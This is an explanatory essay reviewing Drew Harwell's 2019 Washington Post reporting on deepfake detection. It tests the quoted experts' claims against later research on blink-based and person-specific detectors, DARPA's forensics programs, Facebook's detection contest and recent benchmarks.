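# Drew Harwell's reporting on deepfake detection, and how its claims held up

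## What Harwell reported and whom he quoted

Between November 2018 and June 2019, Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at The Washington Post, wrote several articles about manipulated video and the researchers trying to detect it. The best known, *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos*, appeared on June 12, 2019. Harwell reported that researchers across the United States were hurrying to build software that could catch computer-generated fakes of candidates before the 2020 presidential election, and he gave their message as "We're not ready." The headline also quoted "We are outgunned," a remark by Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in telling real images from doctored ones. Farid said that people working on synthesizing video outnumbered people working on detecting it by 100 to 1. Two days later, the science magazine Undark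 repeated both of Farid's remarks in *Citing National Security, Researchers Race to Foil ‘Deepfake’ Videos* (2019).

The House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes on June 13, for which the security analyst Clint Watts (2019) prepared *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*. Campaign officials told Harwell that they did not know how to prepare and were counting on the social networks to remove the worst fakes. But the networks had no common policy. YouTube had just removed a doctored clip of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that Facebook chose to keep online.

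The tools for making fakes kept improving. A group in Moscow had unveiled a system that needed only a few still photographs of a person, and a team that included Stanford and Princeton researchers had built one that let users change what a speaker appeared to say by editing a transcript. Harwell's article was more cautious than its headline. He wrote that no deepfake had yet caused a political scandal in the US, and he reported the researchers' view that the most pervasive problem might be real footage with a false caption.

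### What a deepfake is

Harwell wrote about both deepfakes and low-tech fakes. A deepfake is video, image or audio of a person made or altered with deep-learning software, which picks up patterns from large numbers of examples. The word dates from 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023). A low-tech fake is a misleading clip made by ordinary editing, such as slowing or cutting, without AI.

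The technique that people most often associated with deepfakes in those years was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Engineers train two neural networks together. The generator, G, turns a string of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes any image x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the collection of real images and not from G. Training alternates between the two. The engineers adjust D so that real images score high and generated ones score low, then adjust G so that its images score higher with D, and then go round again. Both adjustments act on a single quantity:

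$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

V is large when D rates real images near 1 and generated images near 0, so D is trained to raise V and G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Farid explained the process more simply in PBS's *Why deepfake videos are becoming more difficult to detect*, saying that when the exchange is repeated a few billion times, "the computers are teaching each other how to make better fakes."

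Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its best possible state at every round, the generated images come to match the real ones exactly, and D outputs ½ for every image, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem concerns idealized networks, and the generators of 2019 fell well short of them, so it doesn't prove that detection is hopeless. A discriminator that grades one frame at a time also can't assess how a face moves, but a separate program can.

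*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019) describes three kinds of deepfake. A face-swap replaces the face in a video with another person's. Makers of non-consensual pornography used this method, as did hobbyists who put famous actors into films they never appeared in. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, to match a new audio recording, as in the actor Jordan Peele's well-known fake of Barack Obama. In a puppet-master fake, the target's head movements, eye movements and expressions follow those of a performer sitting in front of a camera. Harwell described puppet-master fakes slightly differently, as placing the target's face onto an actor's body, but that is closer to a face-swap.

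### What a detector does, and how researchers score it

A detector is software that classifies a video as real or fake based on the footage itself. Harwell listed the clues that researchers had tried: the shape of light and shadows, blurring around the features, the softness of hair and clothing, missing blinks, and a particular politician's habitual head and face movements. Sharp, high-definition fakes were often the easiest to catch, because more detail leaves more room for mistakes. But social media sites recompress videos at lower quality so that they load and transfer faster, which can erase the traces a detector relies on.

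Most detectors give each video a score, and someone must choose the cut-off beyond which a video counts as fake. A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer real videos but misses more fakes. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real videos wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. Jacob Goldstein-Greenwood explains in the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* (2022) that the area can also be read as a probability. For a detector, it is the chance that a randomly chosen real video ranks as more authentic than a randomly chosen fake. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

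Goldstein-Greenwood warns that AUC ignores the different consequences of different errors, and for a social network this is a serious gap. A detector that caught every fake and wrongly flagged 1 percent of real videos would have an AUC of at least 0.99. On a site with a million uploads, 100 of them fake, it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 real videos. Harwell gave no AUC or other figure for the detector from Farid's team and wrote only that it had "scored high in accuracy".

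### The articles in order

Reprints have muddled the dates, since newspapers that bought Harwell's articles from the Post often ran them a day or more later.

The earliest article in the run concerned a low-tech fake. On November 7, 2018, the White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, shared a clip that seemed to show the CNN reporter Jim Acosta chopping down on an intern's arm as she reached for his microphone. Critics and outside experts concluded that someone had sped up the key moment, but the Infowars contributor who first posted the clip denied changing its speed. MIT's *Speeding up footage* credits the Post's November 8 report to Harwell, and the text survives as the Bangor Daily News' *White House shares doctored video to support punishment of journalist Jim Acosta* (2018). In the article, Jonathan Albright of Columbia University argued that such clips are riskier than entirely fabricated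 ones because they contain a grain of truth.

In December 2018, Harwell published a long article on fake pornography, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted on January 6, 2019, as *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019). In a shorter companion piece, which the same paper reprinted as *How fake-porn opponents are fighting back*, Farid, then at Dartmouth College, said that the specialists building detection systems were "still totally outgunned". The phrase is therefore about half a year older than the headline that made it famous, and the "still" suggests that Farid had held the view for some time. The June article added a ratio that was not in the December piece.

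Harwell's report on the slowed-down Pelosi clip followed on May 23, 2019. The same day, Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) quoted Farid's comments to Harwell and gave Farid's affiliation as Berkeley. The Independent in London ran Harwell's *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* (2019) on May 24. The copy of the June 12 article in The Gazette of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is dated June 13.

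### The experts and where they differed

Most of the predictions in these articles come from Harwell's sources, who disagreed with one another. In the June article, he quoted five people at some length on detection and its limits.

Farid, the most practical of them, wanted news organizations to have his team's detector so that they could check newsworthy videos as they surfaced. Harwell noted that forgers who get hold of a detector can study its code and find ways around it. *The deepfake detective*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, raised the same worry about giving forgers a blueprint. A forger with a copy of a detector could in principle use it as the discriminator in a GAN and train against it.

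Nasir Memon, a professor of computer science and engineering at New York University, told Harwell, "I worked on detection for 15 years. It doesn't work." For videos on Facebook or WhatsApp, he said, "it may never work." He also said there was no money in detection. He was more worried that people would stop believing real footage, and he cited the image of the man in front of the tank at Tiananmen Square, which he said had moved the world because people trusted it.

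Matt Turek ran Media Forensics, the detection program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had launched in 2016. He aimed for less than perfect detection. Turek said states had always been able to manipulate media, but a strong enough detector could burden groups with fewer resources until faking was no longer worth the risk. By that standard, a detector can be useful even if it misses many fakes.

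Siwei Lyu directed a computer-vision lab at the State University of New York at Albany. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) had shown how to expose deepfakes by their lack of blinking, and soon afterward a forger wrote to Lyu to say that the flaw was fixed. Lyu also worried about the effect of videos that viewers knew were fake. "Everybody knows it's a fake video. But they watch it," he said, and he thought the impression would be hard to remove. If he was right, even a perfect detector would prevent only part of the harm.

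Sam Gregory, a program director at the human-rights group Witness, said Farid's method worked for top politicians but would do nothing for local politicians, journalists and others who were open to attack. Agarwal and colleagues had deliberately fitted their technique to particular individuals. They chose national leaders and candidates because of the risk to elections, and built the technique from hours of footage of five American politicians. Gregory wanted the platforms to build a "shared immune system" against viral fakes instead. A month later, in Fortune's *Fighting deepfakes gets real* (2019), he added that companies releasing tools for creating synthetic media should also release tools for detecting it. According to Knowable Magazine, Witness held a workshop on deepfakes with technologists, activists, journalists and people from the platforms in June 2018, before any of Harwell's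 articles.

Some of this disagreement comes from the experts having different tasks in mind. Memon was talking about anything people might share on WhatsApp, recompressed and from an unknown source, while Farid was talking about a newsroom with one suspicious video of a senator and time to examine it. They could both be right, but a method that works only in Farid's case does not answer Gregory's objection. Harwell's readers could not tell from "We are outgunned" which of these tasks the researchers were falling behind on.

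### What readers learned about the sources' interests

Truepic, a San Diego authentication company, records a file's origin and edits when the file is made so that others can check them later. On December 11, 2018, Truepic (2018) announced that it was buying Fourandsix, a photo-forensics firm Farid had co-founded, and that Farid was joining Truepic's board of advisers. According to Truepic, DARPA had licensed Fourandsix's photo-checking technology for Media Forensics that year. The companion piece on fake porn, which ran within weeks of the deal, identified Farid as a "Truepic adviser". It also quoted Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, who expected a cat-and-mouse game that would "probably" last forever.

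The label is missing from the syndicated text of Harwell's June article. He disclosed that Google, Microsoft and DARPA had helped to fund the research on Farid's detector, but neither The Gazette's copy nor the equally full one in the Valley News mentions Truepic. The Valley News added subheadings, introduced Memon earlier, and has a conference taking place "this week" where The Gazette has "next week". Both copies quote Gregory several paragraphs before explaining who he is, which suggests that somebody rearranged the text before either paper received it. The same edit could have removed a line about Truepic, so the omission is certain only for the syndicated version.

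The Wall Street Journal told its readers more in July 2019, reporting that Farid had a financial stake in Truepic and that DARPA had funded his research. The Counter Extremism Project reposted that passage under the title *'Deepfakes' Trigger a Race to Fight Manipulated Photos and Videos* (2019). In written testimony to Congress that September, Farid (2019) disclosed that he was a paid adviser to Truepic.

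The connection matters because Harwell also wrote in the June article that some researchers considered the problem of compressed video insurmountable and had turned to authentication, which would need the agreement of phone, camera and website makers and could take years. Six months earlier, in Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes* (2018), McGregor had said that getting Truepic's technology into phone cameras and social platforms would probably be a 10-year quest. Pessimism about detection was good for a firm selling authentication. But Farid was also promoting his own detector, and a complaint about being outnumbered is at least as good an argument for funding labs like his. Neither interest makes the 100-to-1 figure wrong, but readers of the syndicated article could take only one of them into account.

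### The claims to test

- Farid: for every person working on detecting fake video, 100 work on synthesizing it.
- Memon: detection does not work on the videos that people share on Facebook and WhatsApp, and may never work.
- Memon: there is no money to be made in detection.
- Forensic researchers: even a promising detection method is only of temporary use, because forgers adapt.
- Farid's team: a detector of facial habits catches all three kinds of deepfake and withstands recompression.
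- Gregory: that detector would protect top leaders but not local politicians or journalists.
- Turek: a strong enough detector would make faking not worth the risk for groups with limited resources.
- McGregor: getting authentication into phone cameras and social platforms will probably take ten years.
- Researchers whom Harwell did not name: somebody will use a deepfake for maximum damage, possibly on the eve of the 2020 vote.
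- The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron: people will escape blame by dismissing real footage as fake, an advantage they call the liar's dividend.

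## Two detectors from the articles, and how long they lasted

Harwell's June 2019 article described two detectors in enough detail for a reader to follow up on them. One looked for missing blinks, and forgers had already found a way around it. The other, which Harwell called "potentially groundbreaking," modeled how a particular politician moves while speaking. How the two detectors fared later is a fair test of the researchers' claim that even a promising method is useful only temporarily.

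### The blink detector

Healthy adults blink every two to ten seconds, and a blink lasts between a tenth and four tenths of a second. The people in early deepfakes hardly blinked because the software had learned from photographs with few closed eyes and couldn't draw them well. Li and colleagues estimated that a photo with an exposure of a thirtieth of a second has about a 7.5 percent chance of catching someone mid-blink. The share of such photos online is lower still, because people seldom post pictures of themselves with their eyes shut.

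The detector that Li, Chang and Lyu described in June 2018 first finds the face in each frame and marks points around the eyes, nose and mouth. It then moves, rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are level and in the same place in every frame, which removes the effect of head movements. It cuts out a rectangle around each eye, and a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, reduces each cropped picture to a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, processes the lists in order and estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The memory helps when the eye is small and a single frame is ambiguous, since an eye that has just blinked is probably open again a moment later. Li and colleagues counted a blink whenever the probability rose above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames.

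This system had a reported AUC of 0.99 for telling open eyes from closed ones in test videos containing 32 blinks. On the same task, an image network without the memory scored 0.98, and a simpler method that compares the eye's height with its width scored 0.79. These figures don't measure how well each method tells fake videos from real ones.

In a smaller test of that, described in the published paper, Li and colleagues collected 49 real videos, mostly interviews and presentations, and made a corresponding face-swap for each. Their system counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. Every fake fell below 10 blinks a minute, which they took as a normal human average, but they didn't report how many of the real videos also did. The videos averaged ten seconds. One blink in that time is within the range the paper gives as normal, but it works out to only 6 a minute,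 so the person would look fake. Lyu, in *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye*, put the detection rate at over 95 percent, but a newsroom couldn't work out from that figure alone how many real videos the system would flag.

Lyu expected forgers to respond, and explained in the same essay that they could add blinking by training on photos of closed eyes or on video sequences. According to Harwell, the email from the forger who said the flaw was fixed came two weeks after the discovery. Harwell didn't report that anyone had examined this person's fakes, so two weeks is only the time it took a forger to claim success. Firmer evidence had appeared by the turn of the year, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted Harwell's companion piece, which described recent pornographic deepfakes whose faces appeared to blink naturally. In 2019 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the next generation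 of software had incorporated blinking and that the test was "now less effective."

That is weaker than saying the test had stopped working, since it could still catch fakes made with old software. Li and colleagues had also suggested studying the pattern of blinks, because blinking too often is suspicious. But in a later essay, which The Talking Machines reposted, Lyu's group described looking instead for flaws that forgers could not easily fix, such as a generated expression that doesn't match the exact position of the head.

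### A model of one person's habits

Programmers can repair a missing blink because it is a fault in the software. Farid's team looked for a conflict between the face in a video and the habits of the person shown. Boháček and Farid (2022) explain in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* that Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. In a face-swap or puppet-master fake, the expressions come from an impersonator, who has different habits. In a lip-sync fake, the mouth matches the new audio while the rest of the face still matches what the person originally said.

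The method turns ten seconds of video into 190 numbers. A free program called OpenFace2 measures facial action units in every frame. These are movements of particular facial muscles, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. Agarwal and colleagues used 16 of them and left out the blink, which didn't distinguish one person from another well enough. They added four more measures: the nod of the head, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the vertical gap between the lips. Twenty measures make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. For each pair, x and y, the team computed the Pearson correlation over the 300 frames of the clip:

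$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x_t is the value of x in frame t, and x̄ is its average over the clip. The correlation is close to 1 if the two measures rise and fall together, close to −1 if one rises as the other falls, and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship. If Obama always lifted his head as he smiled, the correlation between those two movements would be near 1 in his real clips and probably lower in an impersonator's.

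The last step is a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns what one person's real clips have in common and rejects clips that differ too much from them. The team trained it only on real footage of that person, though they tuned two of its settings with clips of other people. They left out fakes because the techniques for making them were changing too fast for anyone to gather a representative collection, and because a classifier that had learned to tell Obama from random people would have misjudged almost all the lip-sync fakes, in which most of the face really is Obama's. The team had 12.5 hours of usable speech for Obama and as little as 2.2 hours for Elizabeth Warren.

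### The Obama results

Agarwal and colleagues tested the Obama model on ten-second clips and on longer segments, scoring each segment by the median score of its clips. They also tried a reduced set of 29 correlations and then recompressed the videos. The table gives the AUC for telling real Obama footage from each alternative.

| Alternative | 190 features, clips | 190 features, segments | 29 features, clips | 29 features, segments | 29 features, recompressed clips |
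|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Lip-sync | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Puppet-master | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Comic impersonator | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Random people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Harwell's statement that the system scored high on several kinds of fakes is accurate for Obama, the only politician for whom the team tested all three kinds of deepfake (face-swap, lip-sync and puppet-master). For Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Warren, the team tested only face-swaps, impersonators and random people, and the average AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98.

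A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the cut-off someone would actually use. In the paper, a "true positive" is a real clip that the system recognizes as real, and a "false positive" is a fake that gets through. Suppose a newsroom wants to let through only 1 percent of lip-sync fakes. With all 190 features, the system would then recognize just 30 percent of real ten-second clips, so the newsroom would wrongly flag 700 of every 1,000 genuine clips of Obama. If it let through 10 percent of the fakes, it would still flag 400.

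The system does much better with longer footage. At the 1 percent cut-off, it recognizes 70 percent of real segments, so the newsroom would wrongly flag 300 of every 1,000. That is still too many for an automatic filter, but a journalist checking one suspicious video could treat the score as a reason to look further.

Using fewer features raised the lip-sync AUC for clips from 0.83 to 0.95. The researchers built the smaller set by repeatedly adding the correlation that gave the best accuracy, until accuracy peaked at 29. The five most useful correlations all involved the mouth. However, the team chose the 29 using a random tenth of the test clips, including all three kinds of deepfake. Each clip starts five frames after the previous one, so neighboring clips share 295 of their 300 frames, and a random tenth of them covers nearly all the fake footage. The improved scores therefore come from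 fakes that were also used to choose the features, and the detector might have missed more lip-sync fakes made with other software. The paper gives only AUCs for the 29 features, so there is no matching figure for how many genuine clips the newsroom would flag.

Farid's team was right that the method withstands recompression, at least in the test they ran. When they saved the videos again at a much lower quality in H.264, a common video format, the AUC for lip-sync clips fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and for face-swaps it stayed at 0.93. A general-purpose detector's AUC on the same face-swaps fell from 0.84 to 0.71. The facial-movement model relies on coarse movements, which survive compression better than pixel-level traces do. One extra round of compression is a mild test, though, because a shared video may be recompressed by several apps.

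Changing the setting hurt the detector's performance far more. The team had trained the Obama model on his weekly addresses, in which he speaks to the camera. It had an AUC of 0.91 for clips from other videos of him facing a camera, including the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death. In interviews where he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down as he thought, the AUC fell to 0.61 for clips and 0.66 for segments, not much better than guessing. Adding interviews to the training footage raised the figures to 0.82 and 0.87.

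Harwell's article doesn't mention this limit, though his readers needed to know about it more than about the result on compression. A fake meant to ruin a candidate might well imitate an unguarded moment, and a weekly address is a poor guide to how someone behaves when unguarded. Agarwal's doctoral thesis, *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (2021), reprints the study with the same figures and lists this problem among the method's weaknesses. Another weakness it lists is that the measurements are reliable only when the speaker faces the camera.

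### From Obama to Zelensky

In mid-March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. The fake was crude, and Zelensky had warned the public to expect one, so people quickly recognized it. Boháček and Farid built a model of Zelensky in case better fakes followed.

They kept the 20 facial and head measures and added 12 for gestures, the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. Pairing the 32 measures gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 correlations. To account for differences in setting, they trained on more than eight hours of footage from public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and interviews in an armchair.

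Facial measures alone were no longer enough, catching only 17.4 percent of clips from lip-sync fakes that a company had made for the test. Gestures alone caught 12.1 percent. Together, they caught 94.9 percent, as well as every clip of the surrender video. The combined model recognized 97.1 percent of real Zelensky clips, so it would wrongly flag about 29 in 1,000. The most informative correlations were between his nodding and his arm movements.

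The Obama figures make the poor result for the face alone less surprising. Boháček and Farid had set that cut-off to accept 95 percent of real clips. The Obama model with 190 features let through a tenth of lip-sync fakes even when it accepted only 60 percent of real clips.

The high figures for the combined model come from a small test. The lip-sync fakes totalled two minutes, and the surrender video lasted one. Boháček and Farid also divided overlapping clips at random between training and testing, so some footage appeared in both, whereas the Obama study had kept its training and test segments apart. They expected the combined model to stay reliable for "at least a few years," because forgers were concentrating on faces and voices and would find hands difficult. But a forger can crop the hands out of the picture. Later that year Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against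 deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, added the voice to the model.

### People without hours of footage

Farid's own later papers support Gregory's objection that the method protects only top politicians. The Zelensky paper calls a model for each person practical for a few world leaders and "otherwise impractical." Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, say the approach is "unlikely to scale" because it requires a customized model.

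One way to cover more people is to train a single network on thousands of them. Agarwal's thesis includes work from 2020 in which a network learned from videos of 5,994 people to recognize individuals by their expressions and head movements. To check a suspicious video, the system compares the face and the behavior with a library of genuine videos. If the face matches one person and the behavior another, the video is probably a face-swap. The method needs no new model for each person, but it works only on face-swaps, and the library must contain genuine footage of the people concerned.

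A detector that needs no reference footage could protect anyone, but so far such detectors have been less accurate or less robust. Murphy, Cook and Cuve (2026), in *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes*, looked for movements that are unnatural in any human face. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.694 on 94 test videos, well below the Obama model's 0.95 for face-swaps. The studies used different videos and measures, and Murphy and colleagues chose simple classifiers that people can interpret. Still, the gap suggests that much of the strength of Farid's method came from being tailored to a specific person.

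Norman and Farid used face-recognition software to measure how much a face's identity varies over a video, because in face-swaps it tends to vary either too much or too little. Unlike the 2019 method, their detector needs no footage of the real person, and it was 96.6 percent accurate on face-swaps like those it had trained on. But it initially lacked the resistance to compression that the 2019 method was known for. When they cut the video's bitrate, the amount of data per second, to 75 percent of the original, accuracy fell to 71.6 percent. Retraining on compressed samples brought it back to 94.9 percent.

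A few photographs of a person may be enough to detect fake still pictures of them. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025) reports that a detector with knowledge of a specific face did better than general detectors on both face-swaps and entirely synthetic faces. This could help a local journalist whose pictures are online, but a still picture has no movement to check.

### Newer fakes

By January 2026, Lyu no longer considered the visible clues reliable. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026) wrote that video generators now produce stable faces without the flicker, warping and distortions around the eyes and jawline that had once been reliable evidence. He considered the results good enough to fool non-experts on low-resolution video calls and social media. By June, Farid had stopped trusting his own eyes, according to a New York Times report that Schonauer (2026) relayed in *State of the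 Art*. Both were talking about what people can see, and software may still find traces that people miss. But software can also become less effective as fakes change. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) found that a general detector lost over 30 percent of its recall, the share of fakes it catches, on fakes made with techniques only six months newer.

Lyu's essay has a more specific warning for Farid's approach. The new generators separate a person's identity from their motion, so a forger can apply one performance to many faces. The motion still belongs to somebody else, so the mismatch that Farid's team relied on remains. But Lyu expects future systems to also capture how a particular person moves, sounds and speaks, so that a fake "behaves like person X over time." That would remove the mismatch. As remedies, he recommends authentication and forensic tools such as his own lab's.

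The most recent test of person-specific detection is more encouraging. In October 2026, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues presented a detector in *MOTIF* that is trained on real videos of thousands of people and then needs only genuine reference videos of the person it is checking. They tested it on face-swaps, lip-sync fakes and animated faces from four datasets, including output from newer programs such as FaceFusion, LivePortrait and LatentSync. It beat two earlier person-specific detectors on every dataset and every kind of fake, at both high and low video quality.

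Affatato and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of information contributed to accuracy, and the results fit poorly with the idea behind the 2019 paper. The shape of the face alone gave almost all the accuracy of the full description, and following the face over time added only a limited amount. Their system describes faces differently from Farid's, so this doesn't show that the habits he measured were unimportant. Tracking lip movement in three dimensions was also useful, and it helped most where the rest of the description was weakest.

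None of the four datasets contains videos from Sora 2 or Veo 3, the consumer generators that most worried Lyu in January. The test shows that a descendant of Farid's approach works on many face-swapping and face-animation programs, but it doesn't show how well the approach works on those two generators.

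## Were the detectors outgunned?

Farid's remark could mean that too few people worked on detection, or that their software was losing to the forgers' software. The two readings need separate evidence because the size of a field doesn't determine the quality of its tools.

### A hundred to one

Farid gave no method for his ratio, so it is best read as a specialist's impression of his field. The closest thing to a head count comes from a contest for new detectors that Facebook launched six months after Harwell's article. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models for a share of $1 million. If all of them counted as detection researchers, a ratio of 100 to 1 would require more than 211,000 people working on synthesis. But most probably didn't work on detection outside the contest. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) also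 report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that about 40 percent of final submissions scored worse than a program that gave every video a 50 percent chance of being fake.

Funding is easier to trace than the number of people, because much of the money came from DARPA. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017) lists $17.0 million for Media Forensics in fiscal 2016. The next year's document lists $19.1 million for 2017, $28.9 million for 2018 and a request of $23.0 million for 2019, which makes about $88 million over four years. Futurism reported that the agency had spent $68 million in two years, but that figure equals the sum of the three annual figures in the 2017 document, so it probably covers three years and includes money that DARPA had only planned to spend.

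Even $88 million overstates the spending on deepfake detection. The program began before the word "deepfake" existed, and the 2017 document's plans don't mention GANs, which appear only in the February 2018 document. A fair comparison would also need a total for synthesis, but research on fake politicians is hard to separate from research on film effects and phone filters. Harwell's broader claim that detection had long received less attention and funding than synthesis is plausible, but the figure of 100 to 1 remains a guess.

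### What DARPA paid for

In 2016, analysts checked suspicious pictures slowly and by hand. Media Forensics was meant to give them software that would check pictures quickly and produce a score. Its first manager, David Doermann, had tools that could detect a car added to a photograph of a race, an example Euronews (2018) showed its readers.

Turek, who succeeded Doermann, described the finished tools in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. They checked the digital traces in a file, the physics of the scene, and whether the content made sense. Each check produced an integrity score, and another program combined the scores so analysts could start with the most doubtful files. DARPA also paid for models of how prominent people move their heads and faces, the approach Farid's team had taken. Turek compared the tools to a spam filter and said they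 wouldn't solve the whole problem.

More than a dozen academic and corporate groups took part, including GRIP at the University of Naples. GRIP's *DISCOVER* page lists the group's projects under both Media Forensics and its successor, Semantic Forensics, which started in 2020. DARPA (2021) named Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and Berkeley as leaders of the Semantic Forensics research teams. Military & Aerospace Electronics put Kitware's contract at $11.9 million and SRI's at $11 million.

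Semantic Forensics looked for mistakes of meaning, such as a generated face with mismatched earrings. DARPA's *SemaFor* explains that this might favor the defense because a forger has to get every detail right if a defender needs to find only one error. Suppose a fake has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent checks. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. But the same arithmetic applies to real videos. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the 20 together flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The approach therefore favors the defense only if each check almost never raises a false alarm.

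The program ended in September 2024, and DARPA has since tried to get other people to use the results. It had already opened a public catalog of the software and announced a series of contests for detecting generated images (DARPA, 2024). DARPA handed the contests to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of a product-testing organization (*Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025). The contractor Aptima is responsible for finding commercial buyers, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

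### Money in detection

Harwell's article included a small counterexample to Memon's claim that there was "no money to be made" from detection. Amber, a start-up, was testing its detector with corporate clients who feared fakes of their chief executives.

A market for deepfake detection has since grown up. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 commercial models from seven providers: Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Sensity AI and the German research organization Fraunhofer. The providers charged so much per query that the team could afford to run only the best few models on the full collection. The Pentagon has given Hive a prototype contract, according to a Breaking Defense opinion piece (2026) that criticizes the military's reliance on detection. Farid co-founded GetReal Security, which sells deepfake detection to businesses.

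Memon's statement was too strong as a forecast, although having paying customers doesn't prove that any of these firms makes a profit. He seems to have been thinking of ordinary social media users, who still have little reason to pay. The buyers turned out to be companies and governments that stood to lose money or secrets.

### Why detectors fail on new material

Memon's bigger claim was that detection "doesn't work" on the videos people share. Compression is one reason it might not. To shrink a video, an encoder divides each frame into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones, often to zero. This can remove the pixel-level patterns that some detectors rely on. The encoder also leaves faint block edges and smears in genuine footage, which a detector can mistake for signs of forgery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*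 (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

Detectors can also fail on fakes from unfamiliar generators. A detector learns whatever distinguishes the fakes in its training data from the real videos. If those fakes are face-swaps, it may learn to find the seam where software blended a new face into the original frame. Programs that generate a whole scene from a written description leave no such seam because they never paste in a face.

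### The Facebook contest

Facebook's contest tested both weaknesses. The company paid actors to be filmed and gave entrants about 119,000 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were deepfakes, mostly face-swaps. The organizers then ran the entries on 10,000 clips the entrants had never seen, half of them fake. Half of the clips came from the internet and half from new footage of the actors. The organizers had also altered many of the clips by blurring them, changing their frame rate or encoding quality, or adding distractions such as a cartoon dog mask.

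The best accuracy on the public test set was 82.56 percent. The eventual winner, a model by Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18 percent on the hidden clips, where random guessing would score 50. On the internet videos alone, the best AUC was 0.734.

Results at particular cut-offs give a better idea of what such a detector could do. When Seferbekov's model flagged only enough internet videos to catch a tenth of the fakes, 98 percent of its flags were correct. When it flagged enough to catch nine-tenths, only 54 percent were. And these figures come from a test set full of fakes, whereas Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one upload in a million might be a deepfake. They proposed a weighted precision to correct for this:

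$$wP = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\, FP}$$

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, FP is the number of real videos it flags, and α is the ratio of real videos to fakes in ordinary traffic divided by the same ratio in the test. With α at only 100, the 98 percent falls to about 33 percent and the 54 percent to about 1 percent. Memon was right about the detectors of 2020 for screening uploads, but a journalist with one suspicious video could still have learned something from a very high score.

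### Fakes from the wild

The contest mostly used face-swaps made for the purpose. Chandra and colleagues instead collected videos, recordings and pictures that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on X or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists at first. The collection includes 45 hours of video from sites such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Because it contains files as people encountered them, it is closer than the contest to the case Memon had in mind.

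Three open-source video detectors that had scored AUCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87 on their original test collections scored 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50 on the new one. The last two did about as well as random guessing. The paper's abstract gives the average fall as 50 percent, but the average for these figures is about 41 percent. The best commercial video model was 78 percent accurate and caught about 77 percent of the fakes. Training an open-source detector on part of the new collection raised its accuracy to 75 percent, so the commercial model's lead may come mainly from newer training data.

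Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would be at least 90 percent accurate, but they inferred this from how often their own labelers agreed, after excluding files the labelers couldn't decide on. The labelers could search for the original footage and read fact-checkers' reports, while the software had only the file. The comparison still suggests that looking for a video's source helps more than examining its pixels more closely.

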